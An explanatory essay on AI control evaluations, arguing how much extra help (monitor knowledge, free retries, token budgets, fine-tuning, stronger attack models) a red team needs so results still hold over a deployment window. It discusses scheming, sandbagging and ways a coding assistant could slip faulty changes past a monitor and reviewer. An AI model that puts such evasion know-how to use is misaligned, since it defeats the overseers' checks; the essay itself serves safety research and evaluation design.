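# Extra red-team affordances as a safety margin in AI control evaluations

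## What a control evaluation shows and why the red team gets extra help

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI system would prevent an unacceptable outcome if the system tried to cause one. These safeguards, called control measures, include monitoring, restrictions on what the system can access, and checks by people. A red team of people and the models they use acts as a hostile system and tries to cause the outcome. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues described the method in 2023, and others have since proposed it as a basis for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting.

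An affordance is anything the red team may know, use or do. The red team usually gets more affordances than the deployed system will have, such as inside knowledge, repeated attempts or extra AI assistance. The surplus can serve as a safety margin, so that a good result still holds if people, or the model itself, later find ways to draw more capability from the same model.

Suppose a company has an AI assistant that writes changes to its software. A second AI model, the monitor, reads each change and flags anything suspicious for an engineer to review. The company wants to ensure that no deliberately faulty change reaches its live software. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main way developers oversee the agents (AI systems that work through long tasks on their own) they deploy internally.

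### The inference

Suppose the red team spends a month trying to get a faulty change past the monitor and the engineer, and fails. The company would like to conclude that the assistant would fail as well. Written out, the argument runs:

The first premise is that if the assistant could get a faulty change into the live software while the company relies on this test, the red team could have done so during the test.

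Premise 2: The red team tried and could not.

Conclusion: The assistant cannot get a faulty change into the live software while the company relies on this test.

The argument is valid, so any doubt must be about a premise. The evaluators observed what premise 2 describes. Premise 1 compares that with something nobody has observed, and it can be false for ordinary reasons. The red team may be worse at attacking than the assistant, or may not have tried very hard. The test setting may differ from the company's real one in a way that matters. The engineer may grow careless after six months without an incident.

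In practice evaluations tend to yield rates rather than flat failures. Write r for the share of the red team's attempts that succeed, s(t) for the share of the assistant's attempts that would succeed at time t, and θ for the highest share the company can accept. The evaluation estimates r. The company needs

s(t) ≤ r ≤ θ

for every t in the deployment window, meaning the period for which it relies on one evaluation before repeating it. Extra help for the red team raises r. That makes the left-hand inequality easier to believe and the right-hand one harder to meet, so the help has a price. With too much of it, safeguards that would have worked perfectly well fail the test.

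A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one. If the red team gets a faulty change past the safeguards by means that the assistant would also have, the safeguards have a flaw, regardless of whether the red team or the assistant is smarter.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, treats a control evaluation as a substitution, in which the developer replaces the untrusted model with a "bounding adversary" meant to be at least as dangerous. The evaluation measures the adversary, so its result applies to the model only if the adversary is in fact at least as dangerous.

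### Two teams and a judge

The fullest description of how such an evaluation might run comes from Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. They add two roles to the red team. A blue team designs the control measures and argues that they would hold. A judge keeps the process fair and decides when the evidence is sufficient. The process then repeats four steps:

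1. The red team lists safety properties that it thinks the system could violate despite the current measures. It proposes a way of attacking, and a set of evaluations that would show whether the most important property fails. For the coding assistant, that property might be that no deliberately faulty change reaches the live software.
2. The blue team may object that the proposal is unfair. The judge then decides whether the violation would be serious enough to sink the safety case, whether the evaluations are a good way to check for it, and whether the attack is fair. If any answer is no, the red team has to come back with something else.
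3. The red team runs the evaluations and the judge weighs the results.
4. If the judge finds the measures sufficient, the teams go on to the red team's next proposal. If not, the blue team changes the measures and a new round begins.

The rounds end when the red team has no more proposals that the judge will accept, and the developer can then deploy the system with the latest measures in place. The red team may keep making proposals after that, and the judge can pause or restrict the deployment in response. Balesni and colleagues call this a basic skeleton and note that nobody has tried it extensively in practice.

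One of their short invented examples is about an automated software engineer, much like the coding assistant. The red team points out a gap in the permissions that could let the model work unmonitored. The blue team changes the system so that a user must actively give permission. The red team cannot repeat the exploit, and the judge is satisfied.

In step 2, the question of fairness determines what extra help the red team gets. In another of the invented examples, the safeguard is a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. The judge twice refuses to let the red team use the probe's inner workings, after the blue team objects that other measures would prevent the model from doing so. The judge does let the red team see the probe's outputs and adjust to them. The deployed model could not learn from its errors in that way either, but the judge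 considers the difference "a reasonable safety margin". Balesni and colleagues do not say how the judge decides what is reasonable. Elsewhere they warn that giving the red team full control over a model's internals would make the evaluation impossible for the blue team to win and lead to the rejection of safe and effective safeguards.

### Control, inability and alignment

A company could try to avoid all this by showing that its assistant is harmless to begin with. Balesni and colleagues sort the options by breaking the risk into factors. Their concern is scheming, by which they mean that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend:

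P(scheming system causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, given that it will scheme)

An inability argument against the first factor is that the assistant cannot reason its way to a scheme. One against the third is that it could not write a faulty change that mattered, even with no monitor in place. An alignment argument is against the middle factor: the assistant could do harm but would not want to. A control argument is also against the third factor, but takes the other two as given. It is that the monitor and the engineer would stop the assistant even if it were hostile and skilled.

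The control argument is attractive because the company does not have to know its assistant's goals. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) expected developers to rely first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness (roughly the alignment argument), and finally on the judgment of credible AI advisers. Inability arguments stop working as AI systems improve, because useful and dangerous skills develop together. They argued that a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably also have some of the abilities that dangerous-capability tests measure.

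Alignment arguments are not ready to take over. In 2024 Balesni and colleagues thought they could support a safety case but could not carry one. Two years later,  

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Part of the reason, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, is that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

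So a good deal now depends on control, and safety documentation has begun to reflect that. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) reports that OpenAI says every research workload in which agents run must be linked to an approved safety case.

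### Is the red team better than the system?

Balesni and colleagues treat control arguments as a kind of inability argument that takes the safeguards into account. Control arguments therefore depend on the same assumptions as other inability arguments: the developer has thought of all the unacceptable outcomes, the tests resemble the real paths to them, and the evaluators have elicited the system's capabilities. They also depend on some assumptions of their own: the control measures stay effective over time, nobody steals or tampers with the system, and both teams have a reason to do their jobs properly.

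The margin depends most on the assumption that the red team is better than the AI system at defeating the control measures. Without this assumption, we can infer little about the assistant from the red team's month of failure against the monitor. Balesni and colleagues admit that they know of no strategy that would reliably show the assumption is true, and they are unsure whether it can hold for sufficiently capable systems. Instead, they list reasons why it may be plausible for now, nearly all of which are affordances: the red team can learn from failed attempts, knows things the system does not, and can use tools and trusted AI helpers.

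Clymer and colleagues set a slightly lower bar, requiring only that the red team be "sufficiently competitive" with the system. They think a developer could justify that claim for moderately capable systems on much the same grounds. They doubt that this would work for a system with superhuman output, which might also produce plans that no red team had considered. But they add that a system that spends most of its computing on assigned work may not have enough left to out-plan a red team that does nothing but plan, though they say it is unclear to what extent this holds.

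The red team's strength can affect the result of a control evaluation. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) kept the deployment scenario and tasks fixed and found that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%, depending on how far they had optimised the test attacks. A company that had stopped testing at the low figure would have had a good result for a poor monitor. They conclude that using such a rate as evidence about deployment requires a separate argument, as does any claim that the test is conservative, and that making such an argument convincingly remains an open problem.

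A capable red team may also hold back, because finding a flaw can delay a release. Balesni and colleagues suggest outside evaluators as one remedy. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports a step in that direction, with Apollo Research, one of the four, set to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Better incentives make the red team more likely to do its best, but they do not show that its best effort exceeds the AI system's.

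### Elicitation, scaffolds and token budgets

Comparing the red team with "the system" is difficult because what a model can do depends on how people run it. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as better prompts, access to tools like a command line, and picking the best of several answers. Further training on the task is another technique. An evaluator may elicit a model's abilities poorly, and the model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

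A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. With a scaffold, the coding assistant can open files, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, whereas the same model without one can only answer a question about a piece of code.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often about the length of a short word. A token budget limits how much text a model may read and produce in one attempt. Evaluators use it as a measure of inference compute, the computing used to run a model rather than train it. A larger budget lets the assistant check its work and start over, when it might otherwise have to submit its first draft.

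Any of these can change after the evaluation is finished. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. If the company gives its assistant a better scaffold in the fourth month, the monitor has to guard against a version of the assistant that the red team may never have simulated.

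A worked example in Balesni and colleagues, with invented numbers, shows how this could undermine a result. An agent that prepares training data succeeds in about half of its harmful attempts when no control measures are in place. Under the final set of measures, automated monitoring misses 1% of attacks and human reviewers miss 0.5% of the ones it flags, so 1.495% go uncaught (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005). The agent fails at half of those through its own mistakes, which leaves about 0.75%, and the judge accepts the risk. If the agent stopped making those mistakes, the figure would double to about 1.5%, even with every safeguard performing exactly as it did in the test. If its attacks also became subtler, the two miss rates would rise.

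The example safety case covers a one-year deployment and includes the claim that the agent's capabilities will not significantly increase in that time. Evaluators can rely less on that claim if they add a margin by testing the safeguards against an attacker that is better than the system they measured. Clymer and colleagues ask for something similar in inability arguments, where the developer shows that the gap between what the system can do and what would be dangerous is wide enough that better scaffolds are unlikely to close it. In a control evaluation, the gap is between the red team's tested ability and the system's measured ability.

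Redwood Research doubts that a developer could build a bounding adversary for the entire machine learning research community, meaning a red team that accounts for every improvement researchers might make. It recommends forecasting improvements, watching for them and repeating the evaluation as conditions change. If the model stays secure on the developer's servers, the red team then has to stay ahead of the coding assistant only until the next evaluation. The developer must still decide how much extra help the red team needs for a result to remain valid throughout the deployment window.

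## What the margin has to cover

The extra help has to cover the difference between the system evaluators measured and the system the company will be running at the end of the deployment window. Part of this difference is the elicitation gap, s, which is what the model could already do on the day of the test but evaluators did not get it to show. The rest is the elicitation gain, g(T), which is what better methods or more resources add over a deployment window of length T, while the model's base training stays the same. The extra help must also cover sampling error, e, because evaluators see only a limited number of attempts, and luck can make the red team look further ahead of the system than it is.

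Let c be the system's measured ability. Its real ability on the day of the test is c + s, and by the end of the window it may reach c + s + g(T). With a margin of m, the red team performed at c + m, but its real lead may be smaller by e. The red team is therefore still at least as able as the system on the last day if

m ≥ s + g(T) + e

Here s is a difference in ability, whereas s(t) in the earlier inequality was a success rate. If the condition holds, and more capable attackers succeed at least as often as weaker ones, the assistant should succeed against the safeguards no more often than the red team did.

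The developer has to measure all of these quantities on the same scale and say which scale it is. A success rate is a poor choice because it cannot rise above 100%, and going from 90% to 95% may take more skill than going from 50% to 55%. A time horizon has no such ceiling. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If improvements multiply the time horizon, counting them in doublings is convenient because doublings can be added together.

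Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding assistant completes half of its two-hour test tasks. With better prompts it could already complete half of its four-hour tasks, so s is one doubling. The company expects new methods to add half a doubling over three months and allows another quarter of a doubling for sampling error. The margin then has to be at least 1.75 doublings, so the red team must perform like a system with a time horizon of about 6.7 hours. To show this, evaluators would have to test the red team on the same tasks as the assistant. Those tasks should also resemble attacks on the safeguards, since an assistant may get better at long programming jobs without getting better at deceiving a monitor, or the reverse.

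The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for providers of the most advanced AI models, has a similar list. Providers that sign it agree to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to account for "under-elicitation of model evaluations" and "capability improvements after the time of assessment", which correspond to s and g(T). The condition above leaves out another item on the list, the possibility that the safeguards may get weaker, as when the engineer grows careless. Measurement error comes up separately, in the rules for arguing that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one.

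### Spending the margin twice

Suppose the red team performs at four hours instead of 6.7. The company can truthfully report a margin of one doubling over the assistant's measured two hours. But the assistant could already do four-hour tasks, so the red team has no lead on the first day. Nothing is left for g(T), and the first improvement to the assistant's prompts or tools puts the assistant ahead. A developer makes this mistake if it uses the same margin to answer concerns about both poor elicitation and later improvements.

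Poor elicitation also makes a margin look larger. If the evaluators had put in less effort and measured the assistant at one hour, the company would have reported a margin of two doublings with the same red team and the same assistant. The red team's real lead is m − s. A careless measurement raises m and s by the same amount, so the lead doesn't change. A developer that improves its elicitation may therefore report a smaller margin but have a better safety case.

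*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim is a claim about a testing configuration if it does not state how the evaluators elicited the model. Likewise, a reported margin means little unless the developer also states the prompts, tools and token budget it used to measure the assistant.

Some improvements are hard to classify as part of s or g(T). Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software vulnerabilities. With a new scaffold, the same model later exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. The improvement was part of s if a competent team could have built that scaffold at the time of the first test, and part of g(T) if it took a new idea. The sum is the same either way, but a developer can reduce g(T) by shortening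 the window, whereas it has to cover s from the first day.

### People's methods and the model's own efforts

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation, which use much the same techniques. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on how dangerous a hostile person could make a model by building a scaffold for it, fine-tuning it or otherwise interacting with it. Generalization-bounding elicitation does the same for the danger that something in deployment will bring out behaviour that the tests did not. For both purposes the developer needs a bounding adversary, which may stand in for a person or a model.

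If the deployment does not change, finding a stand-in for human attackers is a fairly simple matter of comparing labour and skill. In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. When outsiders publish better scaffolds, the contractors can use them too.

The stand-in for a model is another model, or a version of the same one, that behaves as badly as the original plausibly might. Developers can use a "helpful-only" version, trained to carry out any request, or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. But the stand-in may perform worse than the original would, without anyone noticing. Sandbagging is one possible cause, but Redwood also lists more ordinary ones. A model may retain some aversion to harmful tasks. It may also imitate people, so that when it has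 to fool a probe, it writes what a person would write instead of working out what would fool the probe.

A control evaluation needs both kinds of bound. The attacker is the model, so s is mainly a problem of generalization. Much of g(T) comes from people, but they need not be hostile, so a developer that considers only malicious users would overlook some of them. For example, an engineer might give the coding assistant better tools to get better code, and a hostile assistant would then have those tools too.

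Most of Redwood's argument is about stationary deployments, in which the model and its environment stay fixed. There, g(T) is zero and the condition reduces to m ≥ s + e. This fits Redwood's brief mention of a safety margin, which allows only for imprecise elicitation. Real deployments change, and by recommending repeated evaluations, Redwood treats a changing deployment as a series of stationary intervals. Any change within an interval still counts towards g(T), where T is now the length of the interval.

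The model may also change without anyone modifying it. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that cannot develop biological weapons at first, but works out the missing steps after training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. A coding assistant that keeps notes between tasks could improve in a similar way, so its deployment is not strictly stationary.

### Three deployments

How much of this the margin has to cover depends on who can improve the model after the test. If the coding assistant stays on the developer's servers for three months with the same scaffold, tools and token budget, the margin has to cover little beyond what the model can work out for itself during its tasks. Researchers elsewhere may publish a far better scaffold in the second month, but nobody will connect it to this assistant. Re-evaluation after three months can replace a margin for anything people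 invent in the meantime. It helps less with s, because evaluators who repeat the same test with the same methods will probably miss the same abilities.

The arrangement also relies on nobody stealing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a copy. Barnett and Thiergart argue that preventing theft is critical whenever a safety case depends on advantages that only the evaluators have. Theft is a bigger problem for a control evaluation because a thief can run the copy without the monitor, and no advantage given to the red team would help with that.

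A developer may instead sell access to its model through an interface, and customers then build their own scaffolds. The margin then has to cover the ingenuity of every customer, and of the researchers whose methods they borrow, as well as the model's own. The European Commission requires signatories to at least match the scaffolds and tools they expect, including those that customers already use with similar models. This requirement mostly reduces s, because evaluators can already obtain or imitate such scaffolds. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's protocol for severe risks from its models, evaluators also try to assess the systems that people will probably build with a model, given suitable scaffolds and inference compute. Google adds that others may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than it puts into assessing risk.

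Re-evaluation can replace some of the margin here, because the developer still holds the weights. The developer can test a new public scaffold against the safeguards and restrict access if they fail. But customers will often use a scaffold before the developer hears of it, and some will keep theirs private. So the margin has to cover the time from when a better scaffold appears until the developer has found it, tested it and responded. For private scaffolds, that may take the rest of the window.

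If the weights are public, the margin would have to cover any attack that anyone could devise for as long as copies exist, so T has no end. Anyone can fine-tune the model, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that attackers are then in essentially the same position as evaluators. Re-evaluation can still warn people, but the developer cannot recall the copies. A margin would be of little use anyway, because users can leave out the monitor. But a company that downloads such a model and runs it as its own coding assistant, behind its own monitor and with a fixed scaffold, decides who may modify that copy. For that copy, it is in much the same position as a developer with a model on its own servers.

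### Easier tasks and alert thresholds

Two other gaps have similar names. One is the "margin of safety" that Clymer and colleagues ask for in inability arguments, where the developer tests the system on easier versions of a dangerous task. Suppose the dangerous task is a real-world cyberattack without human help, and the system manages only the second of several increasingly hard exercises that lead up to it. The margin is the difference in difficulty between that exercise and the real attack.

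On the scale used above, let D be the ability that the dangerous task requires. The easier-task margin is D − c, and it too has to be at least s + g(T) + e. The developer cannot change D, but it can strengthen a red team by giving it more help, though the safeguards may then fail the test. D − c also shrinks as the assistant improves. Once the assistant writes most of a company's software, this margin is probably gone, and the company has to rely on the red team's lead.

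Google defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks if nobody took precautions. Its alert thresholds have a different purpose from a control margin. They flag that a model may reach such a level before the next full assessment, and Google calls the allowance a "safety buffer". In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test models after every three months of fine-tuning progress and every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing. The buffer was meant to cover the interval between tests, so it had to allow for further training of the base model, which g(T) excludes.

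When a model crosses an alert threshold, staff investigate and prepare a response. They may find that the model is still far from the dangerous level and raise the threshold. This process does not test whether safeguards would stop a hostile model. Barnett and Thiergart also object that buffers depend on warning signs appearing well before dangerous abilities do, when both might appear together. A red-team margin does not depend on the order in which abilities appear, though a sudden large improvement could take a model past the red team's abilities, just as it could take one past a buffer.

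Developers have not explained well how wide such allowances are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades a framework that mentions a safety buffer in almost the same words as Google's framework does. The graders had to infer that the buffer probably allows for evaluations that underestimate what a model will do after later enhancements. They asked which enhancements the developer had used, or what forecasts it had made, to ensure the buffer was wide enough. A developer that reports a red-team margin should expect the same questions.

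### Is the model easier to bound than people?

It seems easier to bound what one supervised model can do by itself than everything people may invent. With a fixed scaffold, the assistant has only the tools, information and tokens the company allows, and the company can give the red team more of each. But as Redwood warned, it cannot give the red team more than the whole research community has. This is sound as an argument about g(T).

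It is much weaker as an argument about s. Barnett and Thiergart think a model's abilities are harder to bound when it acts by itself than when people misuse it. For misuse, evaluators only need to find what people could draw out of the model. A hostile model might use abilities that no evaluator had discovered, and might be far better at using them than evaluators are at eliciting them. Fine-tuning helps where people can supply examples of the skill, but, as Barnett and Thiergart write, "We can't train on examples we don't have."

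Redwood agrees that the model is the harder problem for stationary deployments. It points out that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did. An agent that learned to work as people do might score lower, so human demonstrations may not bring out its full ability. But Redwood also notes that a person can spend a week constructing or judging an action that an agent produces in five minutes. That advantage helps a lot while models are not far beyond people, and less afterwards.

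Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities in general. For a control evaluation, the company only needs the red team to find attacks about as good as the assistant's against one set of safeguards, with the tools available in one deployment. Their doubt still applies to this narrower claim, since the assistant might think of something that no red team would. The objection is weaker when the red team can run the same model with more computing power and more information, and strongest when the model's best strategies are ones that people would neither think of nor recognise.

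### When the developer upgrades the scaffold

The argument for bounding only the model's own efforts depends on the scaffold staying the same. Suppose that in the sixth week the company's engineers give the coding assistant a better memory and a larger token budget, adding a full doubling where the company had allowed for half. The assistant's time horizon is now eight hours, against 6.7 for the red team. The condition now requires a margin of 2.25 doublings, but the margin is still 1.75. The model's weights and the safeguards haven't changed, but the model now benefits from the engineers' work, so the old limit on what it could do alone no longer applies.

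A new scaffold is the easiest to deal with of all the human ingenuity that a margin might have to cover, because the company knows what it is going to change and when. It can give the scaffold to the red team, and measure the assistant with it, before the assistant uses it in real work. The improvement then becomes part of the measured ability c in a new evaluation, and the company no longer has to guess its size in g(T). Under the European Commission's chapter, if a deliberate change to a product on the market, such as new tools or more inference compute, undermines the earlier justification, the provider has to reassess before releasing the change. Google, by contrast, ties its check for material capability changes to the end of a post-training run, which a new scaffold doesn't involve.

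Small changes are harder to handle. One engineer might improve the assistant's standing instructions and another might connect it to a search tool, and neither change may seem worth a new evaluation. But if each change adds an eighth of a doubling, four of them use up the half doubling that the company had set aside for three months. The assistant might also make such changes itself, since it writes changes to the company's software, which may include its own scaffold. In that case, a bound on the model's own efforts has to include the scaffolds it could build, unless the company prevents it from modifying its scaffold.

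## What each kind of extra help can stand in for

A company that needs a margin of 1.75 doublings cannot simply hand the red team 1.75 doublings. It can hand over a description of the monitor, fifty more tries or ten times the tokens. It then has to argue that this help is worth at least as much as anything the coding assistant may gain before the next evaluation. For one kind of help and one possible gain, the argument runs:

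Premise 1: The help raises the red team's success against the safeguards.

Premise 2: It raises the red team's success at least as much as the gain would raise the assistant's.

Premise 3: The extra help lets the red team exploit every weakness that the gain would let the assistant exploit.

Conclusion: If the safeguards hold against the red team with the help, they would hold against the assistant with the gain.

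The argument also assumes that the red team was at least as good as the assistant before it got any help.

Premise 1 is hard to test when the safeguards are good. The company can compare the red team's results with and without the help, but if the red team fails every time in both conditions, the help may be worthless, or the safeguards may be strong enough to stop a much better attacker. The company could repeat the comparison with a weakened monitor that lets some attacks through, although help that works against a weak monitor may not work against the real one.

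Premise 2 compares the help with a gain that has not happened yet, so it depends on a forecast.

Premise 3 is easy to overlook because a single success rate doesn't show whether it holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra tries let the red team exploit the monitor's occasional lapses, raising its success rate from 2% to 20%. A better scaffold would let the assistant succeed 10% of the time by planning faulty changes that look like ordinary work. The red team's 20% doesn't cover this risk, even though it is higher, because the company can fix the lapses without stopping the disguised changes. When the company fixes them and tests again, the red team's success rate falls to 1% and the safeguards pass, but the assistant with the better scaffold would still succeed 10% of the time.

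### Knowledge of the control measures

The coding assistant normally doesn't know the monitor's instructions, the score at which the monitor flags a change, or how carefully the engineer reads flagged changes. The red team can have all of this in writing, which can stand in for what the assistant may find out later. An assistant that reads a company's code all day might come across the monitor's settings, or infer the monitor's rules from which changes it flags.

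Sharing information with the red team adds no safety margin if the assistant already has that information. For example, an assistant that maintains the monitor's code already knows what a red team would learn from reading it. Extra knowledge also can't stand in for greater skill, because a red team may know exactly what a monitor looks for and still be unable to write a change that gets past it.

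There is also a limit to how much knowledge the company can give the red team. Once the red team knows everything about the safeguards, the company can't give it more information to account for extending the deployment window from three months to a year. It doesn't need to unless the safeguards change, because the assistant can't learn more about them than the red team already knows. If they do change, the red team needs the new details. But the assistant's tools and methods may keep improving throughout the longer window, and the company can't cover those improvements by adding to the red team's knowledge. It can, however, keep doubling the red team's token budget.

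A company can also give the red team less than the maximum help, as the judge did in the probe example from Balesni and colleagues. If the red team sees only the probe's outputs, the evaluation accounts for an assistant that learns how the probe reacts, but not for one that somehow learns how the probe works.

### Repeated tries with feedback

If the company catches its assistant trying to slip a faulty change into the live software, it will probably switch the assistant off, whereas the red team can try again the next day after being caught.

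Suppose each try has a 2% chance of success, regardless of how earlier tries went. A red team with 50 tries and no penalty for failure succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

For the deployed assistant, let p be the chance that a try succeeds and d the chance that the company catches a failed one. A try can succeed, with probability p. It can fail and get the assistant caught, with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the assistant can try again, with the same chances as before. The assistant's chance of succeeding before the company catches it is therefore

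p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.02 and d = 0.5, this probability is 0.02/0.51, or about 4%, even if the assistant is willing to keep trying indefinitely. Free retries therefore make the red team about 16 times as likely to succeed as the assistant. To reach 64% with the same risk of being caught, the assistant would need to succeed in about 47% of its individual tries, rather than 2%.

That is a large margin, but it depends on d. If engineers get used to false alarms and catch only one failed try in ten, the assistant's chance rises from 4% to 17%. If they treat every faulty change as an honest mistake and send it back for correction, d is zero and the assistant can also retry without being caught. The red team's retries then only match the conditions of the deployment and don't stand in for any future gain.

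The 64% also depends on the tries being independent. If the 2% arises because the monitor has a flaw on 2% of projects and stops every attempt on the others, fifty tries on the same project are no better than one.

Feedback makes retries more valuable, because the red team can learn from its failures. If it learns enough from each failure to raise its chance on the next try by a tenth of a percentage point, it has about a 90% chance of succeeding within 50 tries. People may learn much faster than that, but models may not. A benchmark in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from experience, and the results suggest they struggle to. So a red team made up only of models might benefit from having 50 chances but learn little from them, and the company should have people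 study the failures too.

Giving the red team retries with feedback can stand in for a future assistant that needs fewer tries. A more capable assistant might predict how the monitor will respond without testing it, so that its first try is as good as the red team's fiftieth. Retries are a poor substitute for new kinds of attack. If no attack the red team can think of has any chance of success, all 50 tries will fail, even though an assistant with a better idea may succeed on its first.

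### Compute, samples and fine-tuning

The company may keep the assistant's token budget low to save money. A red team with ten times the tokens can plan for longer and check its work more often. The extra tokens most obviously stand in for a later increase in the assistant's own budget, but they may also stand in for a scaffold that gets the same results from fewer tokens. The company would have to measure how much ability a tenfold budget adds on tasks like these, but it can raise the budget further to cover a longer window.

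Extra compute does not supply ideas that nobody has thought of. In Barnett and Thiergart's example of GPT-4 Turbo, running the old scaffold for ten times as long might have achieved some of the new scaffold's improvement, or none. Even if extra compute matched a new scaffold's average score, it might miss the attacks that the scaffold makes possible. In that case, premise 2 would be true but premise 3 would be false. Extra compute cannot stand in for anything if the attack model gives up long before it reaches the limit, or if it lacks information it needs and could not work out by thinking longer.

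More samples let the red team have its model draft an attack many times and submit only the best draft. Unlike retries, rejected drafts never reach the safeguards, so they can't get caught. If one draft in 20 is good enough, a batch of 50 contains at least one good draft 92% of the time. But the red team still has to recognise a good draft. If it picks at random, its chance of submitting one is 5%, the same as with a single draft.

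Extra samples are therefore best at standing in for an assistant that becomes more reliable, or a scaffold that has it compare several drafts before submitting one. They don't help if none of the drafts is any good. They also provide no margin if the assistant makes thousands of changes a day, because the red team needs many samples just to match the number of chances the assistant gets. The kinds of help can overlap. If people who have read the monitor's code choose the best draft, some of the improvement comes from their knowledge, and the company should not count it under both knowledge and samples.

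Fine-tuning for the task means training the attack model to defeat this sort of safeguard. The deployed assistant hasn't had this training, so it may perform below its real ability when evaluators ask it to try. Fine-tuning therefore mainly covers s, the ability the assistant already had on the day of the test. It may also cover part of g(T) if further training for the assistant's ordinary work happens to improve the same skills. But if the company has already used the fine-tuned model's results to show that s is small, it can't use the same fine-tuning again to cover later gains.

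Fine-tuning does not stand in for gains from new tools or better memory, which come from the assistant's scaffold. Training on a narrow set of attacks could also make the model worse at planning anything else, which would make premise 1 false. Redwood Research also warned that a model that learns from human examples may keep attacking the way people do.

### A stronger attack model

A stronger model can stand in for more kinds of improvement than any of the other extras. If the red team attacks with a model that is better at programming, planning and guessing what a monitor will notice, the company doesn't have to predict which of these abilities will improve in its own assistant. The stronger model might also think of attacks that the assistant would never find with its current methods, no matter how many tokens it had.

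A stronger red-team model does not stand in for any gain in the deployed assistant's ability to attack if the stronger model refuses to attack, or if it scores higher on benchmarks but is no better at defeating a monitor. It may also miss gains specific to the deployed assistant. For example, an assistant that has kept notes on one company's software for three months may know things about that software that a stronger model without the notes does not.

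A larger problem is that a stronger model may not exist. A company that runs a small or older model can usually find a stronger one to attack with, though these systems probably need it least. A developer about to deploy the most capable model in the world has nothing stronger to use, except perhaps a successor still in training. It will want to deploy that successor too, and will then need an even stronger model to test it. The developer therefore has to rely on the same model, more of the other extras, and people.

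### Last year's safeguards and this year's model

Since next year's model isn't available to test this year's safeguards, a developer can have this year's model attack last year's safeguards instead. It would need to keep working copies of the old monitor, review rules and tasks. It would run last year's model against them, then this year's, and compare the results. The difference would show how a year of progress affected safeguards whose designers had never seen the new model.

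The same experiment could measure how much progress the other kinds of help can stand in for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that last year's assistant gets past last year's safeguards on 2% of tasks, and this year's assistant gets past the same safeguards on 9%. Last year's assistant manages 5% with ten times the tokens and 12% with free retries and feedback. Ten times the tokens would then have been too little to represent that year's progress, but retries and feedback would have been enough to match the overall success rate. The developer could also check whether the old assistant with retries and the new one without them exploited the same weaknesses. This is about as close as anyone can get to testing premises 2 and 3 directly, because the gain has already happened.

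The results would still need careful interpretation. One year of progress may not resemble the next. If the developer had published a description of last year's safeguards, the new model's training data might have included it, which would make the model look stronger than it should. The new model has also had new base training, which the margin does not have to cover.

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a way to express such a gap in months. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. (A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers.) So

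lead in months = 12 × difference in points ÷ 14

Suppose a company wants to deploy Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 157.7, and has the red team attack with Claude Opus 5, which scores 161.6. The difference is 3.9 points, or about 3.3 months. That is slightly more than the three-month window in the running example, but not enough, because the margin also has to cover s and sampling error. The scores are also uncertain. The two models' 90% intervals overlap, and taking opposite ends of them gives anything from no lead to almost eight months.

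The number of months also depends on the rate used. In another analysis, Epoch AI found a rate of about 15 points a year after April 2024 and about 8 before. The same gap would equal 3.1 months at the faster rate and 5.8 at the slower one.

This conversion from points to months is rough at best, because the index tracks progress between models and the margin is for gains within one model. Epoch AI attributes progress between models partly to more training compute and partly to better software, which cuts the compute needed for the same capability about sixfold each year. A model that has finished its base training gets no benefit from a larger training run elsewhere, and it can benefit from only some of the software improvements. The rate of progress between models therefore probably overstates a single model's gains in most periods.

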